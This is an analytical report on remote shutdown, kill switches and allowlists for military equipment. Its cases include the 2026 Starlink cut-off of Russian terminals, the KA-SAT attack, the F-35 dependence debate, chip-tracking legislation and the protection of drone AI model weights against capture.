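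They are even less useful for judging the 120-day limit, which covers only mines that still work. CMS's staff treated the duds as dangerous. Some reported that what they took to be American Gator mines had exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. By then, the batteries should have been flat for many months. Such an explosion shows that a deactivated mine may be unsafe to approach, though it doesn't prove that the mine could still detect a person or vehicle.

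The Pentagon objected that CMS's data were unreliable and that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded munitions. Such confusion does not explain the 1,977 duds, because CMS counted mines separately from the roughly 118,000 other American duds in its sector. The objection about reliability has some support, because CMS reported 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, although the Pentagon had recorded firing only 432. Either the workers misidentified some of them or American forces used more mines than they recorded, in which case the true failure rate could be lower. However, the Pentagon offered no alternative figures and had used CMS's data in its own study. Its project manager for mines had also visited the clearance work and judged CMS's records thorough.

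Battlefield conditions may partly explain why the mines were less reliable in Kuwait than on the proving ground. According to Army manuals, these mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. In one test, an anti-tank mine failed to explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. American mines have also shared a self-destruct design since 1970, so a fault in one type could affect the others.

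Bomb-disposal experts allowed for such failures. Their procedures required them to wait 22 days before dealing with any remaining Gator mines, even though the longest setting was 15 days. Other soldiers often didn't know the mines were there. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and some American units later found themselves driving through the minefields. A device that switches itself off on schedule still endangers its owner's troops until then, so they need to know where it is and how long it will stay active.

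The same family of mines may have been used again in 2026. In March, during the war with Iran, Iranian state media showed what looked like American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, the type that Gator systems scatter. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to say whether it had used the mines. Specialists cited by OSMP (2026), an online archive of munitions images, identified a BLU-91/B in a picture from 26 March. TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026) lists the same three self-destruct settings that the mines had in 1991 and notes that they do not always destroy themselves. No public count exists of how many failed in Iran.

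### Where AI devices differ

A captor can take apart a locked bomb or a dead mine and study it. The United States could accept that risk for the locks themselves. It even offered details of their design to other nuclear powers, starting with the Soviet Union in 1971, to help them control their own weapons. With an AI device, the information inside may be the most valuable thing the captor gets. A code that only blocks use, like the VGI-9's PIN, does not hide the weights, so the designer has to encrypt them and use the code as the decryption key.

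Drones would also need codes far more often than nuclear weapons do. Headquarters sends a nuclear code once, with an order that the crew would have to wait for anyway. A drone unit may launch many times a day while jamming cuts it off from headquarters, so it would have to store codes near the front, where the enemy might capture them too.

The enemy usually gets a drone after its operator has unlocked and launched it, so a launch lock no longer helps. American B-1 bombers had a similar problem, because crews on alert unlocked the permissive action links on their nuclear weapons before take-off. A second control kept the weapons unusable until the crew received another code in flight. A drone that needed a second code near its target would depend on a radio link where the enemy was most likely to jam it.

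A mine's battery is a better model for that part of the flight because it runs down without needing a message. The drone's equivalent is a key that disappears when the power fails. But a mine can take 120 days to go dead, and a captor with a working drone could start copying its memory within hours. The drone would therefore also need an erasure timer like the one suited to the Molniya.

The failure rates that states accept for mines would also be too high for a model shared by a whole fleet, because a single drone that kept its key could expose the model. If each captured drone independently had a 10 percent chance of keeping its key, an enemy with 20 of them would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one readable copy. If the failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 2 percent with 20 captured drones and 63 percent with 1,000.

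## The Starlink cut-off in Ukraine in 2026

Like a locked nuclear weapon, a Starlink satellite terminal is useless without permission, which comes from the network of its American operator, SpaceX. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX cut off terminals in Russian hands along almost the whole front by withholding that permission, without having to find the terminals or send them a command.

### How Russian soldiers got Starlink

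SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, and the service does not work there. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes reports from 2024 that Russians were importing terminals through third countries and registering them to front men. Russian troops in occupied Ukraine used the terminals to get online and relay video from drones. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) dates this use to the end of 2023 at the latest.

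Russian units later put Starlink terminals on drones. They had been guiding some attack drones over Ukrainian mobile networks, using modems and local SIM cards like the one in the V2U. Ukraine responded by finding and disabling SIM cards that moved unusually fast. In the autumn of 2025, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), the Russian drone unit Rubicon began fitting Starlink antennas, extra engines and batteries to the cheap Molniya-2. Pilots could then hunt for targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. The link was hard to jam, partly because a Starlink antenna points up at the satellites while most jamming comes from the side.

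According to Khimich, a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026. The next day, three Shahed drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia’s drones deadlier—and harder to jam* (2026) reports that these drones were also said to have Starlink.

### A speed limit, then an allowlist

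SpaceX first responded by disconnecting any terminal in Ukraine that moved too fast. Reports put the limit at 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, which The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* describes as just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. The limit did not affect stationary terminals, such as those in Russian dugouts. Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had reported on the V2U and was now advising the defence ministry, called it a temporary emergency measure.

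A few days later, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced an allowlist. Ukraine collected the identifiers of terminals it approved, and SpaceX refused service to all others in the country.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January | Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov announces that Ukraine is working with SpaceX |
| 31 January | Many Ukrainian users have noticed the speed limit |
| 1 February | Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, writes that its measures seem to have worked |
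| 2 February | Ukraine's cabinet approves the allowlist |
| 3 February, 23:59 | Registration closes for the first batch of approved terminals |
| 4 February, evening | Russian terminals fail along almost the whole front |
| 5 February | Fedorov announces that Russian terminals have been blocked |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* gives the registration deadline. An officer in the Azov Corps' 12th Brigade gave the time of the failures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*. Other accounts give a single date for these events. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February, while the Polish research centre OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* gives 5 February.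 The earlier date fits Musk's message about the first measures, and the later one fits the allowlist.

The speed limit stayed in place alongside the allowlist. The defence ministry warned that even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. Ukraine's own drones needed an exemption, which they got through Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces.

### Why location was not enough

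SpaceX already used location to keep Starlink out of Russia. According to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink*, terminals started working as they approached the Ukrainian border. Both armies depended on Starlink within a few kilometres of each other, on a front that kept moving. If SpaceX had moved the boundary to the front line to cut off the Russians, a slightly outdated map would have disconnected Ukrainian soldiers where they most needed to communicate.

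Drones made the problem worse because they cross the front line. If SpaceX had switched off all service over occupied territory, Ukrainian drones would have lost their links on the way to their targets, while a Russian drone over Ukrainian-held Dnipro would have stayed connected. SpaceX could not tell the two sides apart by speed either, because their drones fly at similar speeds. It needed to know whose terminal each one was, and only Ukraine could provide that information.

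With an allowlist, Ukraine only had to identify its own terminals. If it had given SpaceX a list of Russian terminals to block, it would have had to identify each one, and a smuggler could have replaced a blocked terminal with an unlisted one. Fedorov called the allowlist the only technical solution, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*.

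### Why the terminals could not resist

SpaceX enforces the allowlist in its own network, which the Russians don't control, so unlike a remote wipe, it doesn't depend on the terminal receiving and carrying out a command. A soldier could keep the terminal in a metal box for a month, and the network would still refuse the connection when he took it out. If he removed the antenna or blocked incoming commands, he would only lose his connection sooner.

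The method disables only what depends on the network. A captured terminal still holds any settings and data it held before, and the captor has time to take it apart. An allowlist would not have affected the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July, because they had no link to cut. The method is much better suited to a handset that queries a remote AI model.

An allowlist is better at stopping smuggled terminals than captured ones. Most smuggled terminals were not on Ukraine's list, so they stopped working without anyone having to report them. A terminal that Russian soldiers take from a Ukrainian trench may already be on the list, and Ukraine can remove it only after learning of the loss.

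### Effects at the front

The strongest claims came from Beskrestnov, who called the cut-off a catastrophe for the Russians on 5 February. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as writing that their command and control had "completely collapsed" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. He had helped bring about the cut-off, so he was not a neutral judge. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Fox Business' *Russian forces lose key battlefield advantage after Starlink terminals abruptly shut down* notes that Reuters could not verify the full scale of the disruption, though Russian war bloggers also acknowledged an outage.

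Ukrainian soldiers disagreed about how much had changed. The Azov officer told Euromaidan Press that the Russians had at first come close to panic and that their drone positions were hit particularly hard, though they kept flying drones. Valentyn Prokopchenko of the Khartia Brigade saw some loss of coordination but "nothing substantial as of now". Both could be right about their own sectors, since a unit with buried fibre-optic cable would hardly notice an outage that cut off a neighbouring unit.

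Federico Borsari, an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thought the cut-off did more damage to the Russians' command of small units than to their drones. This is plausible, even though Ukraine had introduced the measure because of drones, since soldiers on both sides used Starlink mostly to communicate.

Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports a more measurable effect, but the drop does not mean that Russians had generated three quarters of the traffic, because unregistered Ukrainian terminals also went offline.

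The best-known figure is the 201 square kilometres that Ukrainian forces regained between 11 and 15 February. The military analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's General Staff had used the disorder among Russian forces to launch counterattacks. The timing supports his account, since Ukrainian forces attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February, only days after the cut-off. But OSW reports that Ukrainian sources disagreed about whether some of the villages there had been in Russian hands, and official Ukrainian sources did not comment on the total. During the same week, Russian troops advanced near Sloviansk and took the town of Shakhove, which suggests that their command had not collapsed everywhere.

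The Russians had a second communications problem. On 10 February, the day before the period of these Ukrainian gains, Russia's internet regulator began slowing down Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone warnings. The authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, which limits how much it can explain, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the Starlink cut-off. Kolomychenko expected the two restrictions together to cause "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". That seems to summarise the evidence better than Beskrestnov's account. Even so, a few days of confusion can decide a local battle, particularly if the other side knows when the disruption will start.

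### What registration cost Ukrainian users

Under an allowlist, any terminal that someone forgets to register loses service. According to Kolomychenko, Ukraine's military has acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals. Ukraine has not published how many were in use or what share missed the registration deadline, but if, for example, 200,000 were in use and 2 percent missed it, 4,000 would have lost service. Beskrestnov acknowledged that some units lost service because they had not registered in time, but he said that this caused no serious problems and that the vast majority of users had registered.

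Soldiers registered through Delta and could keep ownership of terminals they had bought themselves. Civilians had to visit a government service centre with their identity documents. Russian strikes had cut the power to many of these centres, and queues formed early in the morning. The online service for businesses was not ready when the block began.

SpaceX and the ministry initially updated the list once a day, so a newly registered terminal could take up to 48 hours to start working. Owners could not check whether their terminals had been added, and the ministry cited security in refusing to explain how to appeal against a block. Two days without a connection can be fatal for an infantry company. An army using an allowlist should therefore finish registering its own devices before it blocks the rest, even though the delay gives the enemy more time to use them. Ukraine allowed less than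 three days for registration after the cabinet's decision.

### False registrations

Because SpaceX now accepted any terminal on Ukraine's list, Russia tried to get its own terminals onto it. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says that Russian intelligence recruited people through Telegram channels that advertised "easy money". Two unemployed people in Kyiv allegedly activated more than 70 terminals, at first in their own names and then with forged passports. According to Racurs' *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»*, an agent in Izium, near the front, registered 27 terminals, one of which later turned up with Russian troops in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region. Militarnyi reports that Russia also blackmailed the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war into registering terminals.

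The largest known case came to light on 25 July, when the SBU detained a man in Dnipro and accused him of activating more than 1,000 terminals for Russia (RBC-Ukraine, *Активував росіянам понад 1000 Starlink. СБУ затримала агента РФ у Дніпрі*, 2026). If one person can register that many terminals, the check does little more than record a name. dev.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers is preparing new rules for Starlink* describes a draft limit of ten terminals per person. Under that limit, activating 1,000 terminals would have required at least 100 real or forged identities, and each additional recruit could be caught or confess.

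Ukraine records who registered each terminal, so when it exposes an agent, it blocks every terminal that the agent registered. Russia can therefore lose a whole batch if Ukraine discovers one of its terminals in a Russian position. But Ukraine can count only the false registrations it has found, and these continued into the autumn. On 14 October, 24 Kanal's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026) reported the arrest of an 18-year-old accused of trying to activate 148 terminals.

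Some Russians looked for help online. Kolomychenko mentions Telegram bots whose operators claimed they could activate a blocked terminal remotely. A soldier who used one could not know whether Ukrainian intelligence was running it. To get his terminal activated, he would have to identify it, which might give Ukraine a terminal to block or a position to attack.

### What Russia used instead

According to Beskrestnov, by 9 February Russia was sending the front large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. Its drone units relied more on mesh networks, in which each radio passes on signals for the others. Soldiers also laid more fibre-optic cable and set up Wi-Fi bridges, which take longer to install than a Starlink terminal and are easier to break or jam.

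The Yamal satellites' distance limits their use for steering drones. They stay above the same point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometres, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. A pilot who sees an obstacle on the drone's video and steers away has to wait for two such trips, or roughly half a second, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 13 metres. Starlink's satellites are only about 550 kilometres up, which reduces the same delay to less than a hundredth of a second, not counting equipment delays.

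Russia is also building Rassvet, a satellite network meant to rival Starlink. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms involved in Rassvet, 23 of which were under no sanctions from Ukraine's allies in October.

A drone that chooses its own target does not need any of these links. Russia was testing Molniyas without antennas by May, three months after the cut-off. No public evidence shows that the cut-off prompted those tests, and Russian developers were already working on autonomy before it. But the cut-off gave them another reason to remove the link. If other armies respond to losing communications by removing the link, cut-offs could lead to more weapons that nobody can call back.

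### The exemption that Ukraine lost

On 14 October 2026, the day of the 18-year-old's reported arrest, Ukraine's own drones began to lose their Starlink connections, and Ukraine had received no warning. The drones could use Starlink at high speed only because their Starshield accounts were exempt from the speed limit, and the exemption had stopped working properly.

Accounts of the new speed limit vary. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones were cut off above 160 kilometres per hour on the first day and above 60 to 80 on the second, before the limit rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) found that the limit differed between units and drones, and that at least three units lost contact at 75 kilometres per hour. That is close to the limit for ordinary terminals, so those units may have lost their exemption. Even a limit of 160 seriously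 handicaps interceptor drones, which have to catch incoming Shaheds.

Who gave the order is disputed. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, the US was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior American official said the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House had. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth denied on 20 October that Washington had ordered anything and said the provider was entitled to make such decisions, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на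 фронті* (2026). Kirill Lyukov, who runs a Ukrainian military charity's drone department, did not rule out a software fault.

On 24 October, *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the service was working again, but by 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky was saying that the restrictions were back (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). Two Ukrainian military sources said that at the end of November the restrictions applied only over Russian-occupied territory, and blamed them for cancelled missions and heavy losses of medium-range strike drones (Myronyshena, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). In February, location could not be used to tell the two armies' terminals apart, but combining location with a speed limit was enough to hamper Ukraine's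 strikes while leaving its soldiers' terminals in service.

In February, while others celebrated the Russian outage, an American engineer serving with an Azov battalion warned Euromaidan Press that Musk "could just as easily switch off Ukraine's command and control". Germany is paying for Ukraine's Starshield service under a contract that reportedly runs until April 2027, but the drones still lost their connection in October. Ukraine decides which terminals go on the allowlist, but it cannot make SpaceX provide service to them.

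## Remote shutdown turned against the owner

When Ukraine's drones lost their Starlink connections in October 2026, the cause was either a fault or someone with legitimate control over the service. An enemy can also take control of a service and use it to disable the owner's equipment. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the network of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides internet access across Europe. They used the network's own management system to disable tens of thousands of customers' modems.

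### The attack on KA-SAT

The satellite belonged to the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, hostile traffic from several modems in Ukraine began making it hard for others to stay online. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over roughly 45 minutes. The attack cut off most of the active modems in Ukraine.

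The attackers sent genuine management commands from Viasat's own system, and these overwrote data that a modem needs to join the network. They did not have to imitate Viasat's signals or alter the modems' software. Aerospace America notes that two independent investigations also traced the attackers into the management network, one by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the other by the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, who examined an affected modem.

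Cryptographic signatures are the usual defence against false commands, but a signature shows only that a command came from a system that holds the signing key. Attackers who control that system can make it sign any command. A kill switch for military drones would have the same weakness if one computer at headquarters could sign a shutdown command for the whole fleet.

The attack did not damage the modems' electronics, and a factory reset restored them fully. Some recovered after an over-the-air update, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new modem, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors by the end of March. An army would find it much harder to recover from such an attack. A drone that shuts down in flight will probably crash, and a field computer that erases its keys is useless until someone brings new ones.

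The damage was confined to one section of the network, which served mainly households. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite company Eutelsat, was running that section for Viasat under a temporary agreement after a takeover. Government customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service. An army could similarly limit the damage from a break-in by giving each part of its fleet its own control system and keys.

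Several governments blamed Russia for the attack. In *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, US Secretary of State Blinken (2022) said it was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The Danish Ministry of Defence also concluded, in *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*, that the attackers were targeting the Ukrainian armed forces' communications. An EU declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), dates the attack to an hour before the invasion. According to The Record, Viasat said only that governments had identified who they believed was responsible.

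The harm to the Ukrainian army is harder to judge because Viasat's report does not separate military users from households and businesses. The harm to bystanders is clearer, since tens of thousands of the disabled terminals were outside Ukraine and some of them supported wind turbines. The attackers could reach those customers because their terminals shared a control system with terminals in Ukraine.

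### An attack on a supplier of drone software

In July 2025, hackers attacked Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group that helps convert civilian drones for the Russian army. The group makes "1001", replacement firmware (built-in software) for drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* explains that 1001 removes DJI's flight limits and makes the drones more resistant to GPS spoofing.

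The group gives service centres specially prepared laptops, which receive each new version of the firmware from its servers. It does not let users download the firmware themselves. The hackers got into the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and then switched the servers off. The developers told the centres to disconnect their laptops, which stopped the conversions.

Using the group's own totals, Shakirov calculated in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the centres had been converting 500 to 560 drones a day. At that rate, a week's pause would have delayed 3,500 to 3,900 drones, although Russia had other ways to convert them. At least one outside expert had questioned an earlier total from the group.

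The account of the attack also comes from the developers, who had a reason to play down the damage. They said they checked the firmware that centres had installed over the previous week and found no changes. No one had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, but he thought it reasonable to suspect Ukrainian intelligence, which had claimed part of the credit for disrupting a similar Russian project in February 2024.

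Nobody reported that the attack had disabled a drone. Drones received the 1001 firmware only when someone took them to a service centre, so the hackers could not use the servers to directly reach drones already at the front. The hackers could have done far more harm by secretly adding a shutdown function to the next version. Installing 1001 had freed Russian units from DJI's restrictions but made them dependent on a volunteer group's servers.

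Armies need a similar channel to send retrained AI models to their drones. They can protect it by signing each model on a computer not connected to the distribution servers and having the drones reject anything unsigned. Hackers who seized the servers could then stop the updates but not substitute their own model. A kill switch is harder to protect this way, because someone has to be able to sign a shutdown command quickly at any hour.

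### Could the United States disable an ally's F-35?

A weapon's supplier may have access to its controls without hacking into them. In March 2025, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* links the return of this old rumour to Washington's abrupt decision to cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. According to Fortune (2025), people feared a hypothetical kill switch somewhere in the aircraft's millions of lines of code.

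Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, replied that he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry denied that anyone could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. On 18 March, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." By then, two American allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering which fighters to buy (Breaking Defense, 2025). Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* attributes the story to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

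Outsiders can't easily check these denials, because much of the programme is secret, but no evidence of a kill switch has emerged. TWZ argues that the United States wouldn't need one, since it could cripple an ally's F-35s by withdrawing support:

| What the ally depends on | What would happen without it |
|---|---|
| Spare parts, and repairs to sealed electronics at approved facilities | The jets would stop flying as parts wore out |
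| ALIS and its successor ODIN, the network for maintenance and mission planning | Crews would lose their main way to load mission plans |
| Mission data files, which American facilities program | The jets would be easier to detect and shoot down |
| American satellite communications | Pilots would lose contact over long distances |

The allies pay for the facility that programs their mission data, but American policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. The aviation journalist Bill Sweetman says that Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and that the United States finally refused in 2009. Only Israel has negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, and it still needs parts from abroad.

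An air force that lost American support could keep some jets flying by using up its stocks and stripping parts from other aircraft, but perhaps not for long. Scanlon (2026), in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, reports that the share of the fleet ready for every type of mission fell to 25 percent in fiscal year 2025. This suggests that the jets need a great deal of support even in peacetime, though the figure doesn't measure dependence on the United States.

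In 2019, the United States removed Turkey, an ally, from the F-35 programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system. It also withheld jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for. The United States acted openly, after a long dispute, and did not need access to the aircraft's software.

In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, breaking its software locks to install other software. He did not explain how. He also argued that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters. In *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, Trevithick (2026) objects that jailbreaking the jet would not replace the parts or the mission data, and could provoke Washington into cutting off both.

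Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, accepted that the dependence is real but thought people were wrong to focus on the F-35, because a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would be in serious trouble whichever fighter it flew. The restrictions on Ukraine's Starshield service revived the argument in October 2026, when *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) presented them as a warning to Canada.

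The same dependence would protect a captured F-35, because a captor would have no supply of parts or mission data. Military AI models may similarly become less useful to anyone the supplier stops serving, whether a captor or a former ally, if decoys keep changing and only the supplier can retrain the model. But the model would still work on the day the updates stopped, so withholding updates protects the owner much less than encryption does.

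### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In 2025, China raised similar suspicions about American AI chips. Just after Washington lifted its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 there, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", or hidden means of access (PC Gamer). The regulator demanded documents about a backdoor that could supposedly serve as a remote kill switch (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). Nvidia had made the H20 specifically for Chinese data centres to comply with American export controls.

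Nvidia denied the accusation and argued that such controls would be a bad idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed medical scanners, self-driving cars and air-traffic radar among the machines that use Nvidia's chips. An attacker who found a way to trigger a switch in every chip could therefore endanger hospital patients and airline passengers. As a warning, Reber cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages.

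Nvidia objects to a permanent remote-control switch in the hardware but not to optional software, such as the feature that wipes a lost phone, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). The phone's owner can turn the software off, and the maker can repair any flaws in it.

This is a good argument for devices that stay with their owners, but if the user can disable remote shutdown, a captor may be able to do so too. To work after capture, the shutdown control has to be hard for whoever holds the device to remove. Building it into hardware is one way to do this, but the owner may then be unable to fix a flaw that lets an enemy trigger it.

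Nvidia also had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, though this doesn't make its technical argument wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

While Nvidia was denying that it could disable its chips, American lawmakers wanted to make them traceable. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

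The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text and points out that the department could choose from several methods, such as sending inspectors to count the chips or having each chip answer signals that help establish its location. Rehman criticises the bill for not requiring surprise inspections, since a smuggler who expects a visit can prepare for it.

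None of these methods disables a chip, but the bill could lead to one that does. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the bill would have the government assess further mechanisms, which could include slowing a chip down or shutting it off with a kill switch. Under the March 2026 text, the government would have two years for its assessment and up to two more to impose any "enhanced" mechanisms it considered appropriate. The centre also warns that location tracking could create new security weaknesses.

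The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

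The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its prospects had improved. The day before, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join that bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. That same week, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American government audits.

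A foreign army that bought such chips for a data centre might object even to the tracking. Anyone who broke into the tracking system could learn roughly where the data centre was, and the American government might already know. If a later rule required a kill switch, the army would also have to trust everyone who could send the shutdown command.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has treated a supplier's influence over an AI model as a danger to its own forces. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

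On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

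The two rulings concern different laws, so both could be right. A supplier's influence can be a real risk even if a government also punishes the supplier for what it says. The risk depends partly on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change or withdraw it at any time. If the army runs its own copy on an isolated network, the supplier can't reach it, but has already shaped the model's behaviour through training, and the army may still need the supplier for new versions.

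Keeping a model in the supplier's data centre protects the weights from a captor but lets the supplier cut off the army. An army can avoid both problems by running the model in its own data centre, if the supplier is willing to hand over the weights.

### Zittrain's proposal for exported weapons

Some people want suppliers to have this kind of control. In June 2014, the armed group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS used some of it to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States later bombed weapons it had supplied. That year, in "The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry" in *Scientific American*, Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, argued that designers should consider a way to disable such weapons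 remotely.

His main evidence that kill switches work was that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply that year after Apple introduced one. This evidence is weaker for weapons, because a phone thief usually wants something to sell, whereas an army that captures a disabled tank can still use it for parts, study it or keep it from its owner. Still, ISIS paraded and fought with the equipment it took in Mosul, so disabling that equipment would have made a difference.

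Zittrain suggested giving weapons an authorisation that expires unless the owner renews it with a coded satellite signal. If each authorisation had lasted 30 days, for instance, every tank that ISIS captured in Mosul in June would have stopped working before the attack on the dam in August, unless ISIS had found a way around the lock. Each tank would have needed its own code so that the Iraqi army could keep renewing the authorisation of the tanks it still had.

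A hacker who took over the system that renews expiry dates, as the KA-SAT attackers took over a management network, could stop the renewals for every tank at once. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain claimed that a hacker could not use an expiry date to disable a weapon still in its owner's hands, and could at most keep a stolen weapon running past its date. This is true of a hacker who attacks only the weapon's timer.

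The army would at least have time to respond, which a command to shut down immediately would not give it. If its tanks had 30-day permissions and renewed them daily, they would keep running for about 29 days after the attack. Viasat fully stabilised its network within several days, so an outage of that length would not stop any of the tanks.

Zittrain acknowledged that captors might eventually break the lock, since they would possess the weapon, but he thought the lock could still be worthwhile if breaking it took enough time and effort. He also saw why soldiers might resist it. Tanks start without a key because crews can easily lose one in battle, and designers have accepted that this allows some unauthorised use.

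The risk to the owner depends largely on who controls the switch. Zittrain thought the simplest choice was to give control to the army that receives the weapons, which would have let the Iraqi government in 2014 disable what ISIS had taken. If the supplying country had control, buyers would have the same fear as the F-35's owners, and Zittrain expected many of them to buy elsewhere. He argued that openly declaring the switch would at least let them know the conditions before they bought. The UN Security Council could also control the switch, but he expected a veto to block its use in most cases.

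Kill switches could also increase the supply of weapons. A government that believes it can disable a missile later may be more willing to give it to an unreliable ally. Zittrain warned that if whoever captured the weapons then found an easy way around the switches, the world would be worse off than if nobody had installed them.

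## Kill switches weighed against false commands

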